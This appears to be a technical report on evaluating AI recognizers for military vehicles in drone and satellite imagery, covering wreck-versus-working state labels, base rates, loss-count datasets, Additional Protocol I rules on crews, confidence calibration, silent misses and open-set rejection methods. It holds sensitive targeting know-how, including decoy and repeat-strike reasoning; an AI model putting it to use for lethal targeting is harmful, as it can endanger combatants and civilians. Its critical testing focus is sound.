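A vehicle's ability to move, its ability to fight and the presence of a crew don't always go together. A tank with a broken track can still fire, and an undamaged tank may have no crew. *Is The Tide Turning Against The Turtle Tanks?*, from The Armourer's Bench, describes a video from May 2024 in which a tank with no visible gun drives across open ground behind a mine roller. A classifier that had learned to treat a missing gun as a sign of dismantling would misclassify that tank as a wreck.

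Thermal images do not always show whether a vehicle works. An engine takes hours to cool, so a tank abandoned twenty minutes ago looks like a working one. A burning tank is hotter than either, but a working tank that has stood overnight can be as cold as a destroyed one.

Movement is the best single sign of a working vehicle, but trucks and recovery vehicles can also move disabled ones. In late May 2024, footage of a road accident near Korocha, in Russia's Belgorod region, showed a turtle tank on a transporter. Software tracking that tank before the crash would have recorded it moving at road speed whether or not its engine ran. Lack of movement is weaker evidence that a vehicle doesn't work, because crews hide working tanks under nets for days.

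Earlier images of the same place often help, but a vehicle's state can change between images. The Armourer's Bench followed one turtle tank that first appeared on 6 May 2024. Footage showed it immobilized, and a later clip, published on 23 May, showed it burned out. Because a label that is right on one date can be wrong on another, every state label needs the date of the image it is based on.

### What type labels leave out

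If a recognizer is trained only on photographs of intact vehicles, a knocked-out tank with its turret in place still looks more like a tank than like any other class. Adding wrecks labeled only by vehicle type makes the problem worse, because training then penalizes every answer except "T-72" for a burned-out T-72, which pushes the network to ignore the burn marks.

Public image sets often have no label for a vehicle's condition. *A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset* (Shatnawi, 2026) provides 3,000 images containing 4,990 labeled tanks. Its four classes are tank, drone, people and soldier, so a detector trained on it is scored the same for finding a wrecked tank as for finding a moving one.

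Some wrecks no longer look like tanks. When ammunition explodes inside a tank, the turret may land several meters from the hull, and the detector may draw two boxes or none. So a type recognizer will probably raise false alarms mainly for wrecks that look most like working vehicles.

Developers could add classes such as "burned-out T-72", but 15 types in six states make 90 classes, and the 360 training photographs that Stein and colleagues used would come to four per class. A separate output for state, alongside the one for type, needs less data because the network can learn what fire does to a hull from all the types together. Testers have to score that output separately, because a recognizer that correctly names 50 working T-72s and 50 burned-out ones scores 100% on type whether or not it can tell the two groups apart.

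Tools that search for patterns in a recognizer's errors are unlikely to expose this problem on their own. Alblas and colleagues built one in which a vision-language model converts each test image into a list of numbers. The tool subtracts the average for the vehicle's class, to emphasize the surroundings over the vehicle, and then groups similar images. A second model describes each group in five terms. The tool sorted dog photographs into sensible groups, such as puppies and dogs in snow, but it grouped the 289 vehicle images from Ukraine largely by which of three videos they came from.

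One group of 57 images came almost entirely from the low-quality video on which the recognizer had scored 45%. The description generated for the group was "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", which did not mention the poor footage. A method designed to play down the vehicle is even less likely to reveal that a recognizer fails on burned hulls, so someone has to label the state of each test vehicle by hand.

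### Forty wrecks and four working vehicles

Suppose a road holds 40 wrecks and 4 working vehicles, and a system labels 10% of the wrecks and 90% of the working vehicles as working. On average, it labels 4 wrecks and 3.6 working vehicles as working, so 53% of the vehicles it labels as working are wrecks.

The system's overall accuracy does not show this. The system correctly labels 36 wrecks and 3.6 working vehicles, or 90% of the 44 vehicles. A program that always answered "wreck" would score 91% without finding a single working vehicle.

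The share of correct reports depends on the ratio of wrecks to working vehicles. If s is the share of working vehicles that the system finds, f the share of wrecks that it marks as working, and r the number of wrecks per working vehicle, then

share of "working" reports that are correct = s / (s + f × r)

With s = 0.9, f = 0.1 and r = 10, this gives 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%. In the table, s stays at 0.9 while f and r vary.

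| Wrecks per working vehicle | 10% of wrecks marked as working | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 3 | 75% | 94% | 97% |
| 10 | 47% | 82% | 90% |
| 30 | 23% | 60% | 75% |

A supplier who tests on equal numbers of wrecks and working vehicles can truthfully claim that 90% of the product's "working" reports are correct, yet more than half of those reports would be wrong on this road. The ratio of wrecks to working vehicles also rises during a long battle, because wrecks stay where they are while working vehicles pass through. A buyer should therefore ask for s and f separately and calculate the share of "working" reports that would be correct at the ratio expected in use.

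Showing that f is low takes many wrecks. A system that marked 1% of wrecks as working would still have a 5% chance of getting through 300 wrecks without an error. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a tester therefore needs to run the system on about 300 different wrecks, not many frames of the same few, without a mistake.

Repeated flights add to the false alarms. If the errors depend mainly on light and angle, and so vary independently from one flight to the next, a wreck with a 10% chance of causing a false alarm on each flight has a 65% chance of causing at least one over ten flights. On the example road, about 26 of the 40 wrecks would be mistaken for working vehicles at least once. If the errors instead depend on each wreck's appearance, the same four wrecks would cause false alarms on every flight, and a map of known wrecks could be used to remove them.

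### Published datasets and studies

Battle damage assessment is the military term for estimating what an attack achieved. *Machine-Learning to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images* (Knight, 2022) records a 2022 request to the US Defense Systems Information Analysis Center for research on detecting battle damage in satellite images with machine learning. The research was meant to help develop tools that would automate the physical part of the assessment. A brief search found no published test of software that separates working military vehicles from wrecks in drone video.

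The closest example is the small *Russian Tank Destroyed or Not Classifier* on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Its developer took photographs of Russian tanks from Oryx, an open-source intelligence (OSINT) website that counts losses, and used the tags in the file names to label 487 tanks as destroyed and 228 as other. The developer set aside 15% of the photographs for validation. A network built from scratch classified 73% of these correctly, and one that started from general training classified 90% correctly.

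Always answering "destroyed" would score about 68%, so the first network learned little. The second did better, but its 90% accuracy on about 107 photographs (15% of 715) means about 11 errors. The accuracy figure doesn't rule out that all of these errors fell on the 34 or so tanks that were not destroyed, in which case the network misclassified about a third of those tanks.

Most of the 228 "not destroyed" tanks had been captured or abandoned, because every photograph came from a list of losses. The developer also removed photographs without a usable tag, which would have excluded tanks tagged only as damaged. The network therefore learned to tell burned tanks from intact ones that had been captured or abandoned, and its training photographs probably showed no tanks in combat. The developer warns that the network has limited ability outside its training material and can't tell whether an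 image shows a tank.

Researchers have done more work on buildings and fields seen from satellites.

| Study | Images and labels | Difficulty it illustrates |
|---|---|---|
| *Monitoring War Destruction from Space* (2020) | Satellite images of Syria from 2013 to 2017; a network looks for rubble and craters | Severe destruction is rare, so false alarms can swamp real cases |
| *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (2024) | Two detailed satellite images of a Ukrainian location, with building outlines from OpenStreetMap | Models built for natural disasters may not transfer to war |
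| Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* | Satellite radar images over time; 16,548 labeled cases of damage in 18 areas | Middle grades of damage are hard to use |
| *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine* (2026) | 600 satellite images of fields, 510 of them bombed | Unequal classes distort accuracy |

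The field study's test set has 108 bombed fields and 22 unbombed ones, so labeling every field "bombed" would be 83% accurate. The study therefore reports other measures besides accuracy.

Dietrich and colleagues kept the 10,934 buildings that UN analysts had labeled destroyed or severely damaged and left out the 5,614 labeled moderately damaged. That is reasonable for mapping ruined towns, but it removes the cases where people are most likely to disagree. Dropping the "damaged but mobile" class from a vehicle test would make the test easier in the same way, and the score would not measure performance on those vehicles.

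Results on building damage carry over poorly to vehicles. A building stays in one place, so software can compare the same outline before and after an attack, but no map of outlines exists for tanks. Vehicles are also smaller. The Sentinel-1 radar images that Dietrich and colleagues used have pixels about 10 meters wide, larger than a tank's hull. In an optical image with half-meter pixels, a hull covers about 100 pixels, which is enough to notice a vehicle but rarely enough to see whether its hatches are open.

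The way photographs are selected can bias a new dataset. *CarDD* (2022), a dataset of damaged civilian cars, used a classifier trained on 500 hand-picked photographs to choose candidates from two photo websites. This saves a lot of work, but the classifier favors damage that resembles those first 500 photographs. A military dataset built the same way could contain many burned-out hulls and very few tanks that had only lost a track.

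### How loss counters judge a vehicle's state

People who count losses from photographs have to make the same distinctions by eye. Janovsky, Naalsio and colleagues (2022) list Russian losses on Oryx and link each one to a photograph or video. In June 2026 the list held 23,703 losses, of which 18,686 were classed as destroyed, 988 as damaged, 1,199 as abandoned and 2,830 as captured. "Captured" describes only who holds a vehicle, so a captured tank may be working, stripped or burned out.

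The list's totals give less detail than its individual entries. For the 2022 version of the T-72B, the list counts 3 tanks as damaged and 39 as abandoned, but it marks 26 of those 39 as "damaged and abandoned". It also counts a T-64BV marked "captured and stripped" as destroyed. Training labels taken from the four headline categories would therefore mark most of these damaged T-72Bs as only abandoned.

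Janovsky and colleagues say they can list only what someone photographed, so the true losses are higher. They leave out civilian vehicles, derelict equipment and anything whose origin they can't establish. They try to avoid counting a vehicle twice and to judge correctly whether it was captured or abandoned. They expect many abandoned vehicles to end up captured or destroyed. Other volunteers have found vehicles listed twice, with a different status each time.

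Such revisions are visible in the totals. When the count of Russian tanks passed 2,000, it included 544 captured ones, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Tank Losses in Ukraine Surpass 2,000*. In June 2026 the list had 4,407 tanks but only 538 captured ones, so the editors must have removed or reclassified at least six. Another copy of the Oryx (2022) list, apparently later because its total is 24,041, has five fewer abandoned vehicles than the June copy.

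In those figures, captured tanks fell from 27% of the total to 12%, while destroyed ones rose from 62% to 75%. A classifier trained on photographs from the first part of the war therefore learned from an outdated mix of states.

WarSpotting, another volunteer database, publishes user-uploaded photographs and videos after its administrators check them. The answer on its information page to whether the data can be trusted is "No it can't." Photographs can be forged or attributed to the wrong side, and those online cover far fewer losses than actually occurred. WarSpotting also warns that its recorded dates may be months off from the actual dates of loss. A photograph dated to one month may therefore show a wreck that had already rusted through a winter, which matters to a tester who wants to score fresh and old wrecks separately.

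Which photographs are available depends on who takes them. In 2022, New Lines Magazine's *How Open Source Data Got the Russia Ukraine War Right* cautioned that plentiful images of Ukrainian successes could make Ukraine's position look better than it was. A similar bias affects training data, because drone units have more reason to publish images of a burning tank than of one that drove away.

Old labels may also become harder to check. The Insider's *OSINT project Oryx puts Russia's confirmed losses in Ukraine at 4,390 tanks* reports that the list reached the maximum post size on its blogging platform, so the editors shortened the data in the links. Janovsky said this could make old entries harder to verify. Developers who train on these photographs should save each image with its label and date instead of relying on the link.

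### Repeat strikes, cover and decoys

Drone crews often attack vehicles that can no longer move. The Armourer's Bench describes footage from 10 May 2024 in which a mine had apparently broken a turtle tank's tracks and the crew had left. An FPV drone then attacked it through the open rear hatch. Eight days later, a drone unit of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had found an immobilized, abandoned turtle tank and flown several sorties to damage its engine and main gun.

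Striking a damaged vehicle again can make sense, because an army can recover and repair a tank that has lost only a track. Another attack on a burned-out hull usually achieves nothing. Software that labels both as "wreck" doesn't distinguish the vehicle worth striking again from the one that isn't. Software with no state label could send a drone at either, or at something that was never a vehicle, as in footage of a Lancet, a Russian attack drone, hitting a pile of debris.

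Wasted strikes are hard to count from published videos. Footage shared on 14 May showed a tank, apparently a T-62, burning near Andriivka while a drone struck it from the rear. Four days later a Ukrainian unit published drone-camera video of three more attacks on the same tank, aimed at the shell, the wheels and the open hatch. The publication dates don't establish the order of the strikes, so some of the three later-published attacks may have stopped the tank.

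Wrecks can also be useful to the side that lost them. Infantry can shelter behind a hulk, and a crew can park a working tank among several burned ones or hang scorched panels on it. Software that ignores the mapped positions of known wrecks will then ignore the tank as well. A fresh net and a length of pipe for a gun can also turn a hulk into a decoy that draws drones away from working vehicles. It is unknown how often either army does these things deliberately.

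A test should include a working tank parked between wrecks and a wreck under a new net, both filmed by day and in thermal infrared. It should also measure whether the system rechecks a "wreck" label when the vehicle moves, warms up or has fresh tracks beside it.

### Crews who have left or are surrendering

The main legal rules are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also forbids attacking under the enemy's insignia. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to it. The treaty permits ruses such as camouflage and decoys, which would normally include making a working tank look like a wreck. It forbids perfidy, such as pretending to surrender in order to kill.

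Article 52 limits attacks on objects to those that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. An abandoned tank that the enemy could tow away and repair usually meets this test. A burned-out hull usually doesn't, unless soldiers are using it as cover or a firing position.

Whether the crew may be attacked is a separate question from the vehicle's condition. Article 41 forbids attacking a person whom the attacker recognizes, or should recognize in the circumstances, as *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. The protection ends if the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

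Leaving a damaged tank does not by itself protect its crew from attack. A soldier running from a burning tank toward his own lines generally remains a lawful target unless he is surrendering or incapacitated. Article 42 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects people while they parachute from an aircraft in distress, but the treaty has no equivalent for the crews of ground vehicles.

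A video published on 20 May 2024 shows how little evidence an observer may have. A turtle tank appears to hit two mines, and a crew member runs from it as another explosion, possibly from an FPV drone, goes off beside the tank. The description mentions no sign of surrender, and drone footage may not show whether a running man is wounded.

An immobilized tank may remain a lawful target even if wounded soldiers are still inside, although the wounded are not lawful targets. Lawyers disagree about how much weight an attacker must give to the harm to them.

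A recognizer whose only labels are "tank" and "soldier" can't report raised hands or a white cloth, so the absence of such a report is no evidence that nobody is surrendering. Article 57 still requires the people who plan and authorize the attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. People who surrender are protected even though a drone can't take them prisoner. A legal reviewer should ask how long the operator can still see the vehicle and stop the attack after the software's last detection, because a crew can climb out and surrender in that interval.

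## Checking whether the confidence score warns of an unfamiliar vehicle

Operators seldom have time to examine every vehicle that a recognizer reports. Recognizers usually attach a confidence score to each name, but in tests the score often stays high for a caged tank, a wreck or a type missing from the training images. Operators who recheck only the low scores can therefore leave wrong names unchecked. A vehicle that the detector misses gets no score at all.

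### What softmax compares

The last layer of a classifier calculates a raw output for every type on its list, and softmax converts these outputs into scores. If the list has K types with raw outputs z₁ to z_K, type i gets the score

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the scores add up to 1. The table shows the calculation for two invented images and a classifier with three vehicle types.

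| | T-72 | BMP-2 | Truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tank: raw output | 8 | 3 | 1 | |
| exp(z) | 2,981 | 20.1 | 2.7 | 3,004 |
| Score | 99.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Unlisted vehicle: raw output | 4 | 1 | 0 | |
| exp(z) | 54.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 58.3 |
| Score | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 100% |

The T-72's raw output is half as large for the unlisted vehicle, but its score falls by less than six points because softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs. Subtracting 7 from each output for the familiar tank gives 1, −4 and −6, and the score is still 99.2%. The 94% therefore means that the image fits "T-72" much better than "BMP-2" or "truck", not that the vehicle closely resembles a T-72. The score can be high even when the vehicle belongs to none of the three classes.

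Some unlisted vehicles do get low scores. For example, raw outputs of 2, 1.5 and 1 would give a top score of only 51%. Lee and Kim (2024) tested how reliable this warning is in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*. They trained a network on five of the ten MSTAR types (the 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70) and plotted its top softmax score for 3,502 test images, almost half of which showed the other five types. The unlisted types mostly scored lower, and a single cut-off separated the two groups fairly well. When Lee and Kim swapped the groups and trained on the T-62, T-72, ZSU-23-4, a truck and a bulldozer, the scores of listed and unlisted types overlapped much more.

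The best cut-off was almost the same in both experiments, so a user could not have seen from its value that it now worked badly. Lee and Kim also chose the cut-off using all the test images, including those of unlisted types, which no army has in advance. A supplier's good result with one set of unknown vehicles is therefore weak evidence that the score will work on the next set. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026), which studies ships in radar images, also treats the top softmax score as a baseline and describes it as prone to overconfidence. Scores based on the network's raw outputs or internal features need separate tests.

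### Calibration and temperature scaling

A score of 94% would be useful if 94 of every 100 answers with that score were right. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) makes the general point that a low calibration error, not the softmax formula, justifies reading scores as probabilities.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. With N answers in total and n₁, n₂ and so on in the bins,

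ECE = (n₁/N) × |accuracy₁ − confidence₁| + (n₂/N) × |accuracy₂ − confidence₂| + …

Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 95%, and 54 of them (90%) are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 70%, and 24 of them (60%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points. The result depends on where the tester draws the bins, and it is unreliable for small tests. If fifty photographs of caged tanks are spread over ten bins, each bin has only about five, so chance alone can produce a large ECE.

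Neural networks tend to be overconfident because training keeps pushing their raw outputs apart even when they already name every training image correctly. The loss for an image keeps shrinking as the score of the correct type rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction after training in which the developer divides all raw outputs by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. To choose T, the developer tries different values on labeled images kept out of training and keeps the one that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall. A T above 1 lowers the top score, but no value of T changes which vehicle type ranks first.

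| Temperature | Familiar tank (8, 3, 1) | Unlisted vehicle (4, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 99% | 94% |
| 2 | 90% | 74% |
| 4 | 68% | 54% |

If the recognizer is right about 90% of the time on images like the familiar tank, its score for them is accurate at T = 2. The unlisted vehicle then gets a score of 74% for "T-72", although that label cannot be correct. Raising T to 4 lowers that score to 54%, but it also lowers the familiar tank's score to 68%, which is far too low.

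Unlisted vehicles also make the confidence score too high, even if it is well calibrated for listed ones. If a fifth of the vehicles that receive a score of 94% are of unlisted types, only 0.8 × 94%, or about 75%, of those answers are right. The recognizer's formula can't correct for this, because the share of unlisted vehicles depends on where the sensor is pointing.

### Calibration after the images change

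*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, points out that temperature scaling needs a validation set that resembles the images encountered in use. A developer who chose T on clean photographs has no evidence that it suits vehicles under nets.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) measured how large the error can become on a simple task, reading digits. Its networks were trained on two image collections, one of house numbers and one of scanned mail. After calibration, their ECE was about 1.5 points on similar images but 16.2 points on a third collection, of handwritten digits. Two other measures of calibration error rose roughly eightfold. Training had included all ten digits, so only their appearance had changed, as it does when a T-72 is fitted with a cage.

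The ECE doesn't show whether a detector's scores are too high or too low. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a detector can become overconfident, giving high scores to wrong or badly placed boxes, or underconfident, giving low scores to correct ones. This can differ between classes and between large and small objects, so one product could overstate its confidence in caged tanks seen close up and understate it for distant ones.

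More elaborate ways of estimating uncertainty have the same weakness. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, in which several popular methods, including combining the answers of several networks, were much less well calibrated on data that differed from the training data. Unlabeled photographs from the front don't solve the problem by themselves. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that existing methods for calibrating on unlabeled new images overestimate the model's accuracy on them.

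The broadest comparison comes from Imperial College London. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks, which included sorting wildlife photographs, mammograms and chest X-rays. They tested the models after realistic changes such as a new scanner or a new location. Several things reduced the calibration error on the changed images:

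- Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch.
- Combining several models helped, whichever calibration method they used.
- For a single model, adding unrelated pictures to the calibration images helped. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images. For combined models, the same step often made matters worse.
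- Without any correction afterward, two changes to training worked best together. One replaces the target of 100% for the correct type with a slightly lower figure, and the other penalizes very lopsided scores. On two of the tasks, they halved the ECE compared with standard training.

Recent methods designed for changed conditions did not consistently outperform plain temperature scaling with the texture photographs added. The improvements also often raised the calibration error on familiar images. A supplier who reports calibration only on familiar images may therefore look worse after a change that would help in the field.

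None of the eight tasks involves military vehicles, and in all of them the right answer is one the model can choose. The results are good evidence about which methods to try for caged and netted tanks, but not about how accurate the confidence scores would be. They are even weaker evidence about new vehicle types.

A buyer should also refuse a single calibration figure for a mixed test. Suppose a test has 900 intact tanks, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 95%, and 100 caged ones, with an average confidence of 91% and an accuracy of 61%. If all the scores lie above 90% and fall in one bin, the ECE is 3 points for the whole test but 30 points for the caged tanks alone. A tester can use the paired photographs described earlier, of one tank with and without its cage, to calculate the ECE separately for each condition, and can do the same with nets. For unlisted types, no name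 can be right, so the tester should report the share of images that score above the confidence level operators would trust.

### Vehicles that get no score

A calibration test covers only the detections a system reports. If the detector classes a netted tank as background, it draws no box, so the operator has no low score to notice.

Many detectors include background as one of their classes. If the raw outputs for the part of the image containing the tank are 2 for T-72, 1 for BMP-2 and 6 for background, softmax gives background 98% and T-72 less than 2%. The software then discards that part of the image, and the detector's output is the same as for an empty field.

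In a milder form of this failure, the detector does draw a box around the tank but gives it a score of, say, 20%, and the screen shows only boxes above 30%. Lowering the display limit would reveal the tank, along with more false detections. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that a change of conditions can make systems discard correct detections in this way.

Missed vehicles leave no entry in a detector's log, which can make its recorded performance look better. Suppose a detector finds 95 of 100 uncovered tanks with an average confidence of 88%, but only the 40 least covered of 100 netted tanks, with an average confidence of 90%. Someone who reads only the log would see higher confidence for the netted tanks, even though the detector missed 60 of them.

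Researchers have measured silent misses mainly for pedestrians, since a car that overlooks one may not brake. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested a YOLOv8 detector on everyday photographs. It found 64.3% of the people in them, counting only boxes with a confidence above 50%. They also built a separate monitor that compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model and flags a photograph when the two disagree. With the monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the unflagged photographs, so it still missed about one in six there without a warning.

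The monitor did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of image. Zimmermann and colleagues applied it with the same setting to cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and photographs in bad weather. In the images that the monitor accepted, the detector found 71.4% of the people in bad weather, 11.9% of those in tattoos and 34.2% on average. The large margins over existing methods claimed in the paper's abstract hold for the familiar photographs but not for the unfamiliar images, where a simpler method that measures distance from the training images averaged 32.8%. Netted vehicles are less strange than tattoos, but these figures show that a monitor can lose much of its value under the same conditions as the detector it checks.

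Comparing frames over time is another way to catch a detector's failures. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a detector failed silently in 31 of 100 difficult driving scenarios. A monitor that follows objects over time caught 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In one case, glare caused the detector to lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row, and the monitor raised an alarm because the pedestrian had vanished without leaving the area. *TRIM* (2026) monitors a detector for laser scans of roads by following statistics of the detector's internal activity across several frames. It predicted missed objects better than an otherwise matched monitor that used one frame at a time.

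Tracking can help when a recognized tank drives under trees or into smoke, because losing the track can trigger a warning. If the tank was already under a net when the drone arrived, there is no earlier track to lose, so this warning would not be triggered.

There is less evidence for military vehicles. The camouflage photographs that Stein and colleagues used are mostly close-ups, so little can be learned about misses from their results. They did have to correct missing and false detections by eye after using a detector to draw boxes on their computer-edited training images. In the drone tests at Fuzhou University, even the combined cameras missed three in ten camouflaged targets.

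Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Katie Livingstone in a 2026 report carried by Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He gave no test data and didn't distinguish vehicles the software never found from those it found but failed to lock onto.

To count silent misses, a tester must know where the vehicles are without relying on the software, either by having people label every vehicle in the images or by parking vehicles at recorded positions on a range. Recording the boxes that score below the display limit also helps, because a miss with a score of 20% may need only a different setting, while a miss with no box probably needs new training images.

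### Confident names from a gap in the training images

When the detector draws a box, a closed-set classifier names the vehicle even if its training images have a gap. In Shaya's radar experiment, ten of 40 vehicle types lacked training images at the test angle. Shaya also measured how the other types' images affected the result.

Shaya first trained networks with 230 images of each type, all from one angle, and tested them on images from another. In a second set of runs, ten types kept the same training images, while each of the other 30 got 115 images from the original angle and 115 from the test angle. Shaya rotated the groups so that every type was among the ten once. Any change in the ten types' scores therefore came from the other types' images.

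| Training angle → test angle | Accuracy when no type had images at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten types without such images, when the other 30 had them | Accuracy on those 30 | Images of the ten types that got one of the 30 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

At the largest gap, giving the other 30 types better training images cut accuracy on the neglected ten from 22.4% to 9.0%, and to 2.7% in the worst of the 12 runs. About 98% of the wrong answers named one of those 30 types, compared with about 77% if the errors had been random.

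Shaya's explanation is that the networks learned to treat the look of the test angle as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. The same could happen with cages. If a developer adds photographs of caged T-72s but none of caged BMP-2s, the network may learn that a cage means "T-72", which could make it worse at recognizing caged BMP-2s. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to retest every type after an update, including those with no new images.

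The experiment is limited because it used radar images of civilian vehicles (cars, buses, vans, trucks and a few special vehicles) and varied the angle, not the equipment. The networks also had no option to answer "unknown", so they had to give some name. The results don't include confidence scores, so many of the wrong names may have had low scores that a cut-off would have caught.

Shaya suggests a check that doesn't depend on the score. The system usually has a record of the angle from which it took an image, so it can compare that angle with the nearest ones in the training images for each vehicle type and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This check doesn't extend to a cage or a net, because the system has no record of either and would first have to detect it in the image.

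### The Air Force test of 2021

Writers often cite a military example from *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a December 2021 article on the news site Defense One. It reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer on the US Air Force staff, about an experimental target recognition program.

The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed the scene from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own confidence was 90%. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

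The 90% was the program's estimate of its own accuracy, not an earlier test result. Livingstone's report changes another detail, saying that the program scored about 25% "in real conditions", whereas Defense One describes a test. Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* summarizes the Defense One article, and Livingstone cites it, so all three accounts rely on Simpson's statement and do not independently confirm it.

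Taken literally, his figures imply a calibration error of at least 65 points, four times the error in the digit experiment. But he didn't say how many images the test used, whether missed missiles counted as errors, or whether 90% was an average score or a loose description. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell from his account which one caused the failure. The change in angle alone could have lowered accuracy a lot. In Shaya's tests, a 45-degree change reduced average accuracy to 26%.

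Large drops in accuracy also occur in systems that armies already use. Livingstone cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven, the US military's targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. Her report gives no confidence scores for Maven, so it doesn't show whether they fell along with the accuracy.

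## Testing methods that let a recognizer answer "unknown"

A softmax score compares the listed types with one another, so it can stay high for a vehicle that resembles none of them. To answer "unknown", a recognizer needs a separate score for how well an image fits the list, and a cut-off for that score. Some methods calculate the score from an ordinary trained network, while others change the training so that unfamiliar vehicles are easier to tell apart from known ones. Testers have to check that the method rejects new types and that it still accepts known tanks under cages and nets. Experiments on military vehicles have produced much more evidence on the first than on the second.

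### Scores from an ordinary network

The simplest alternative to softmax is the largest raw output, taken before softmax rescales it. In the earlier invented example, the familiar tank (8, 3 and 1) and the unlisted vehicle (4, 1 and 0) both had softmax scores above 90%, but their largest raw outputs are far apart. The energy score uses all the outputs:

S = ln[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. S is 8.0 for the tank and 4.1 for the unlisted vehicle, so a cut-off of 6 would accept the tank and reject the other vehicle. Many papers put a minus sign in front, so unfamiliar images have the higher energy.

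Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that these scores work. Softmax depends only on the differences between outputs, so the training loss doesn't directly require listed vehicles to have high outputs. They usually do, because the outputs grow when an image contains features the network learned in training. A caged T-72 shows fewer of those features, so its raw outputs can be low too.

Distance methods use the layer just before the raw outputs, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features. Images of the same type usually have similar features. One method measures the distance from a new image to its nearest neighbors among the training images. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the image lies from the average of each type:

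d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f is the new image's features, μ is the average features of the type's training images, and Σ is the covariance, which records how much the features vary within a type and how they vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each difference between f and μ by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. A difference therefore counts for less in a feature that varied a lot in training. The unfamiliarity score is the smallest distance to any type.

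OpenMax, a method from 2016, uses distances to correct the raw outputs. For each type, the developer fits a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the distances between that type's training images and their center. For a new image, the curve gives F, the probability that a genuine member of the type would lie closer to the center. In simplified form, the method then divides each raw output between its type and "unknown":

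new output for type i = zᵢ × (1 − Fᵢ)

output for "unknown" = z₁F₁ + z₂F₂ + … + z_KF_K

Softmax then compares K + 1 answers instead of K. Suppose the method corrects only the highest output, and F is 0.8 for the unlisted vehicle. The "T-72" output drops from 4 to 0.8, the "unknown" output becomes 3.2, and softmax gives "unknown" 80% and "T-72" 7%. If F is 0.1 for the familiar tank, "T-72" still gets 98%.

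### Training that leaves room for unknown vehicles

The reciprocal points method, from 2020, gives each listed type a learned point in feature space that represents everything the type is not. Training pushes images of a type away from that type's point:

score for type i = exp(γdᵢ) / [exp(γd₁) + exp(γd₂) + … + exp(γd_K)]

dᵢ is the distance from the image's features to the point for type i, and γ is a constant that controls how sharply the scores differ. A second term in the loss limits how far the features may move, which keeps the listed types in a bounded region. An unfamiliar vehicle's features tend to stay near the middle, close to all the points, because training never pushed the features of vehicles like it outward. Its largest distance is then small, so the recognizer can reject it.

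Other methods train on stand-in unknowns, which are vehicles or other objects that the network should learn to reject. The Objectosphere loss, from 2018, treats them differently from listed vehicles:

loss for a listed vehicle = −ln p(correct type) + λ × max(ξ − ‖f‖, 0)²

loss for a stand-in = −(1/K) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_K] + λ × ‖f‖²

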